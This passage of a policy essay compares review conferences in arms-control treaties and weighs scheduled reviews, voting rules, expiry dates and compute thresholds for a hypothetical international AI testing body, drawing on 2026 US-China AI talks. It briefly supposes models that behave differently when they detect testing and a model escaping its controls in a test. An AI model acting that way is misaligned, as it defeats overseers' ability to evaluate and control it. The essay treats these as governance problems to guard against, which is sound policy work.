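The major powers' support matters more after a measure has been adopted. An investigation team can publish its findings over Russia's objections, but a ban on landmines does not clear the minefields of a country that has not joined. Even when the major powers agree to a text, they may not carry it out. The nuclear powers accepted thirteen disarmament steps in 2000 and carried out few of them. The major powers took part in negotiating the laser ban and joined the protocol, but they had little use for the weapon anyway. It is harder to tell what their agreement adds when a rule would require them to give up something they value, because they have rarely accepted such a rule.

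### Treaties joined only by the willing

Comparing treaties by how often their reviews reach agreement is unfair to those with difficult members, because a failed review can partly reflect a treaty's success in bringing in states that others distrust. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty to avoid air strikes, and disputes about its conduct then prevented agreement at two reviews. If Syria had stayed outside, delegates might have adopted both reports, but the OPCW would have had much less access to Syria's weapons.

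The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 governments voted for in 2017, is the opposite case. It has 75 states parties; totals of about 100 also count states that have signed but not ratified. Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged more countries to ratify (UN news service, carried by allAfrica, 2026). The conference ended on 4 December, when members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

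The joint declaration from the nuclear ban treaty's first review conference rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, so none was there to object, though 26 signatories and 46 observers attended alongside the treaty's parties (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026).

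Members of the two nuclear treaties discussed artificial intelligence in the same year, which makes the effect of which states belong to each treaty unusually clear. The president of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference removed language on human control of nuclear weapons from his draft after Russia opposed it. Six months later, members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. They could agree easily because none of them had such systems.

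In 2022 members of the nuclear ban treaty gave any nuclear-armed state that joins ten years to destroy its weapons, with a possible extension of up to five, as SIPRI explains. Under the treaty's Article 4, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), such a state must submit a binding, time-limited plan within 60 days. A review conference or meeting of members would then approve it. This gives those meetings more authority over disarmament than any Non-Proliferation Treaty review has had, but they have not yet had to use it.

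Political scientists debate whether more demanding agreements generally attract fewer members, a possibility that Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* calls the "depth versus participation" dilemma. Easier exit might reduce any such trade-off. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines the theory that well-designed withdrawal clauses help environmental agreements attract members. The ban treaty allows withdrawal, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

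Its members found it harder to agree on help for people harmed by nuclear weapons, which they might have to pay for. BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) had proposed that members treat this help, and the clean-up of contaminated land, as a key test of progress, and warned that too much attention to procedure could delay the practical work. Members agreed on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with offers of money from governments and others, but put off the trust fund that would have given the programme more secure funding.

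The conference may still have influenced governments that stayed away. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before. France had widened its compensation law during the conference. The timing fits her argument but does not show that either government acted because of the conference.

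## What scheduled reviews could do for an international AI body

No international organisation can yet require a company or government to submit an advanced AI system for testing. Governments have made weaker arrangements since 2024, and most include some occasion to review progress or decide what to do next.

### Review provisions in existing agreements

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also address risks from private companies, but each can choose how.

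The treaty sets no interval for reviews. Under Article 23, the parties "shall consult periodically", and the organisation's secretary general convenes them "whenever necessary". A majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments, can also demand a meeting. The parties could therefore meet quickly after an incident, but they have no fixed date to prepare for. Each party must, however, report within two years of joining and periodically after that.

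The treaty will be very hard to amend because the Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment and every party must then accept it. One reluctant parliament could delay a change indefinitely. Separate instruments on particular subjects, which the preamble allows for, would probably be easier to agree on, as they were for conventional weapons.

Article 3 also leaves out much of what a body for advanced AI would need to cover. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. China did not help to draft the treaty, so it could join only by invitation and with the consent of every existing party.

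The United Nations has two newer bodies. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a scientific panel of 40 experts publishes one summary report a year. A Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI or can impose duties on anyone. The UN has to support both from existing resources, with voluntary donations on top.

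The Assembly tied their future to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members adopted in September 2024. In the Compact's review clause, the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, members commit themselves to "assess progress against its objectives" at a high-level meeting. The meeting will take place during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The steps leading to it are as follows:

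1. The panel presents its yearly report to the Dialogue.
2. The two chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI.
3. They pass the result to the review of the Compact.
4. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

The last step is loosely worded. The resolution sets no end date for the panel, and the Assembly "may" decide on its continuation, so governments could disagree about what happens if it makes no decision. No single government can close the panel, because the Assembly can vote. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly approved the first experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The experts' terms run until February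 2029.

| | Council of Europe treaty | UN panel and Dialogue | Global Digital Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | When necessary, or when a majority of parties asks | Every year, for up to two days | One high-level review |
| Evidence | Reports from each party | Yearly report by 40 experts | Progress report by the Secretary-General |
| How members can change it | Amendment accepted by every party | Decision of the General Assembly | Decision of the General Assembly |
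| Main gap | Defence and most research before release | Military AI; no duties on states or companies | No legal force |

The UN arrangement comes closest to a scheduled review that could be useful, because it has a date, a source of evidence and a body able to make decisions. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's report *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS+20* shows that members have already begun assigning work to the 2027 meeting. But the Assembly could at most strengthen an advisory panel there.

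Private groups have drafted much more demanding treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. Such a treaty would depend less on later reviews because it would begin with strong powers. But governments would have to accept those powers before they had any experience of working together on AI, which is the difficulty a modest body is supposed to avoid.

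### The American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a body that tests their models needs both governments to cooperate. In May 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first round took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails.

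At their Washington summit later that week, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The next round was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the new working groups, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

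Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but China's public summary did not mention testing. Neither government has announced who will staff the warning channel, which incidents they must report or what happens after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. The article cited Christopher LaRoche's concern that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

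The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. It also reported that they would probably meet again in Miami in mid-December.

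Frequent summits have kept talks between the United States and China moving. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. At present, the talks depend on both presidents wanting to meet. A treaty with a fixed yearly meeting would give officials a reason to keep preparing for talks after relations cooled or a new president took office.

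### The case for scheduled reviews

A government that doubts the value of an AI body could join more easily if the body began with few powers and could gain more only by a later decision. Before that decision, the government could see what the reports contained, whether rivals sent honest ones and whether the staff protected confidential information. European governments gave the same reason for wanting a trial period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Uncertainty about who will gain is probably even greater in AI, since governments cannot know which companies will lead in five years or which risks will matter most.

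A fixed date also makes officials prepare. Ministries have to collect information, developers have to decide what they will support, and outside researchers know when their findings will be most useful. The UN panel's work is timed this way, with a report before each Dialogue. Without a date, a government that dislikes a subject can keep postponing discussion of it.

Reviews also give members an accepted place to bring new evidence. Suppose the staff of an AI body find that models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A government would find it awkward to propose new test rules if the proposal looked like an accusation against one country's developers. At a regular review, members could discuss the finding as routine business.

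### The case against them

States' willingness to join depends on how easily the body can gain powers later. A state that wants only an exchange of reports may stay out if the review clause would let a majority later require inspections of its companies. Giving every member a veto would reassure that state, but it would also make the body less likely ever to gain the powers it lacks. Starting with a weak body does not remove the disagreement over its powers, because governments can foresee what a review clause might lead to.

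Vetoes also let governments block work over unrelated disputes. An AI body would probably include the governments that disagree about Ukraine, Iran and Taiwan. A dispute over a war, or over whether the European Union may speak, could take up a conference meant to discuss test methods. Trade would be a particular danger, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and China might ask it to ease those restrictions in return for agreeing to more testing.

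Scheduled reviews can give false comfort too. Ministers who face calls to act after an incident can answer that members will consider it at the next conference. The body may also look more capable than it is. A yearly total of incident reports might reassure the public even if the reports left out the most serious cases, as the Soviet biological reports did.

Voting rules can limit vetoes, and a careful agenda can limit unrelated quarrels. Slowness is harder to remedy because it comes partly from the interval between reviews, and AI changes faster than any technology the five older treaties cover.

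### How much could change between two reviews

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same performance a year later with about a sixth of the computation. If that rate continued for *t* years, efficiency would improve by a factor of 6ᵗ.

| Time between decisions | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
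| 28 days, as for the chemical weapons vote of June 2018 | 1.15 times |
| 1 year | 6 times |
| 2 years | 36 times |
| 3 years | 216 times |
| 5 years | about 7,800 times |

Suppose members decide in January 2028 that the body will test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A year later, a developer could match the performance of a model at that limit with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model would not have to be tested. By January 2033, the developer would need only about 1.3 × 10²² operations. If members waited for a five-year review, the limit would by then miss models as capable as the ones they had worried about.

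This illustrates compounding and is not a forecast. The result is sensitive to even small errors in the yearly rate. Over five years, a threefold yearly gain would multiply efficiency by 243, and a tenfold gain would multiply it by 100,000. Efficiency measures the resources needed to reach a given result, so a gain of 7,800 times does not make models 7,800 times as capable or as dangerous. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs, and developers may run out of easy ones.

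But recent evidence gives little reason to treat sixfold as an upper limit. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, studied OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) reports that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. METR also had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Neither figure measures algorithmic efficiency, so neither can replace the six in the formula.

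The wait for a decision can also be much longer or shorter than the interval between meetings. A problem can arise at any point in that interval, so members wait half of it on average for the next meeting. If meetings are *T* years apart and each has a chance *q* of agreeing on a remedy, the average wait is *T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The second term is the average time lost to failed meetings.

| Chance that a meeting agrees | Average wait, meeting every five years | Average wait, meeting every year |
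|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 80%, the five treaties' overall rate of final documents | 3.75 years | 9 months |
| 45%, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rate | 8.6 years | 1.7 years |

The real wait for a new power would often be longer, because many final documents add nothing new and failures tend to come in runs. Governments might also agree less often at a yearly meeting, since they can always put a decision off until next year. But even if only 24 per cent of yearly sessions reached agreement, the average wait would be the same as for a five-yearly conference that reached agreement 80 per cent of the time.

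### A small body from 2028 to 2033

Imagine that 60 states, including the United States and China, set up a body with about 50 staff that begins work in January 2028. Governments must report serious AI incidents to it. Its staff also test frontier models (the most capable ones at any time), but only if developers submit them voluntarily. Three problems come up in its first years:

1. In January 2029 the staff find that governments define a serious incident so differently that nobody can compare their reports. They want everyone to use a common form.
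2. In January 2030 they learn that developers use their strongest models inside the company for months before submitting them. They want members to require testing before internal use.
3. In January 2031 a member denies that an incident took place on its territory. Other governments want the staff to investigate.

Under **a five-year review by consensus**, members first meet to consider changes in January 2033, when the three proposals are four, three and two years old. They probably agree on the common form, which requires little of them. Either the United States or China can block compulsory testing on its own, so the conference president would be tempted to turn it into a recommendation. The accused state blocks the investigation. If delegates treat everything as one package, the common form can fail too, and the next conference is in 2038.

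**A yearly conference could decide by a two-thirds vote.** Members would meet every December. If all 60 voted, a proposal would need 40 votes, so 21 states could defeat it. The conference would adopt the common form in December 2029. A year later it could adopt the testing rule even if the United States and China voted against it, as long as no more than 18 other states joined them. In December 2031 it could order the investigation. If the staff needed almost two years, as the chemical weapons investigators did, they would report in late 2033.

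The testing rule would be the hardest of these to enforce. Governments can direct the staff by vote, but the staff cannot test a model that a company refuses to hand over. They could at most publish the names of developers that refused. The outvoted governments could also stop paying or leave, and if the United States and China left, the body would lose access to most of the models it was created to test.

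The body's mandate could expire on a fixed date, say 31 December 2032, unless members agree by consensus to renew it. Who gains bargaining power from the deadline would depend on how much the United States and China value the body. If both have come to rely on it to learn about each other's incidents, the other members can demand compulsory testing in return for renewal, as non-nuclear states won promises in 1995 in return for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. If either government is indifferent, it can demand an end to model testing and threaten to let the body close. Developers may also delay cooperation in the last year, when the body's staff are already looking for more secure jobs.

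| | Five-year review, consensus | Yearly conference, two-thirds vote | Mandate expires, renewal by consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | Probably January 2033 | December 2029 | Probably late 2032 |
| Testing before internal use | Probably only a recommendation | December 2030, but hard to enforce | Possible if both main powers want renewal |
| Investigation | Blocked by the accused state | Ordered December 2031, findings in about late 2033 | Blocked unless the accused wants renewal more |
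| Who can stop a new power | Any member | 21 of 60 members | Any member |
| Worst result by 2033 | No change | The main powers leave | The body closes |

Each clause would attract different members. The current US government might reject all three. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, and his government had already voted against the members of an advisory panel. His government would find the yearly conference hardest to accept, because other states could outvote it on rules for American companies. An expiring mandate would be the easiest to defend at home, as a limited experiment. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a later president might take a different view.

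China has been more favourable to international cooperation on AI, but in 2018 it voted against the decision to identify chemical attackers. It could welcome a body in which it had a veto and still refuse to join one that might investigate an incident in a Chinese laboratory. Countries without frontier developers have little to fear from testing, but many would want something in return for joining, such as training or access to computing power, which the UN resolution already lists among the subjects of the Global Dialogue. Drafters may need to include such aid to win those countries' votes, even though disputes over it may delay decisions on safety.

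The yearly conference gains the most in this example, but it is also the most likely to lose the two members that matter most. One compromise is to require any rule that burdens developers to win the votes of both two-thirds of all members and a majority of the states where frontier developers are based. If only the United States and China qualify, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto over testing rules and the other 58 members would not. If each state with a veto again uses it independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance of no veto rises from 0.2 per cent with 60 vetoes to 81 per cent with two. Real governments act less randomly, but the rule would at least prevent a country that a proposal hardly affects from blocking it on its own.

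The accused state should have no veto over an investigation. If one of the two main powers were accused, it could still keep inspectors out, but the staff could collect evidence elsewhere and publish it.

### Choosing the interval

A conference should review test methods and reporting rules at least once a year. The first broader review of the treaty could come after two years, with others every three years after that, because governments need time to see whether a new rule works. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety have kept up a three-year cycle with thousands of written questions, so the workload is realistic.

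Members also need a way to meet between conferences. The chemical treaty's rule that a third of the members can call a special session is a good one to copy. An AI treaty could also let the head of the body call a session after certain events, such as an incident that crosses borders or a test in which a model escapes its controls. Members would have to define those events in advance, because officials would find it much harder to agree on a definition during an emergency. The American and Chinese warning channel still has no public definition of this kind.

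### Voting rules and expiry dates

Drafters should write the voting rule into the treaty. The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so one party can refuse to agree unless the rules give it a veto over later decisions. If the rules are in the treaty, a conference can start work even when governments are on bad terms, which the members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not do in 2025.

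To prevent a custom of deciding only by consensus, a treaty could require the conference president to circulate a final draft a week before the conference ends. If there were no consensus two days before the end, the draft would automatically go to a vote, so no government would have to take the unfriendly step of asking for one.

An expiry date needs a different default from the one in the example. The mandate could continue unless two-thirds of members vote to end it. Members would still bargain over changes regularly, but one state could not close the body by refusing to agree. Supporters would lose some leverage because nobody would fear a sudden end. That loss seems acceptable, because a closed body would take years to rebuild and its incident records might be lost.

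### The agenda and the evidence

Members should normally decide each proposal separately. At the 2015 and 2022 nuclear reviews, a single dispute blocked agreement on everything else. But strict separation would prevent some useful trades, like the one over nerve agents in 2019. The rules could let sponsors openly link two proposals, while members vote on all others separately.

As at the nuclear safety reviews, an AI conference could also finish its technical work first, settling test methods and reporting forms before it takes up accusations against particular states.

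The body needs more evidence than published research provides. The UN panel could give it a free yearly summary of the science, but the panel has no right to see what companies keep private and does not cover military AI. When METR assessed Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That danger is real, and it would be greater for an international body with Chinese and American members.

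One solution is to let a small technical team examine the evidence on the company's premises and publish only its conclusions, including minority views. Members would then have to state in writing, before the conference, what they accept and what they will do. In EconoTimes's report on the November talks, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details. Test methods would suit this well, since a government can explain how it checks a model for a dangerous ability without sharing the model.

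### Powers the staff and board can extend themselves

Even an annual conference would be too slow for some changes, so the treaty could sort possible changes by how much they would require of governments and companies.

| Change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting forms, test methods, technical limits | A board of about 20 members, on the staff's advice | After 60 days, unless a third of all members object |
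| New tasks for the staff, including investigations | The conference, by two-thirds | At once |
| Testing rules that burden developers | The conference, by two-thirds and a majority of the states where they are based | After six months |
| Compulsory inspections, or limits on developing AI | Amendment or protocol | After ratification, for states that accept it |

In the earlier example, the board could have issued the common form by the spring of 2029, without waiting for a conference. It could also have replaced the limit of 10²⁶ operations before it lost its purpose. Lowering the limit every year would not work for long, because a limit near 10²² would cover many small companies and university groups that pose no unusual danger. A better rule might combine computing power with results on agreed tests, so that the staff could concentrate on the most capable systems, even those built with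 little computing power.

The treaty should name these powers in detail, to avoid a dispute like the one over whether the chemical weapons inspectors could identify attackers. If drafters expect an AI body to investigate disputed incidents one day, they can list investigation among the tasks that a two-thirds vote may assign, even if the staff have no authority to investigate in 2028. States would know before joining that this might happen, so some would stay out, but those that joined would find it harder to claim later that the vote had changed the treaty.
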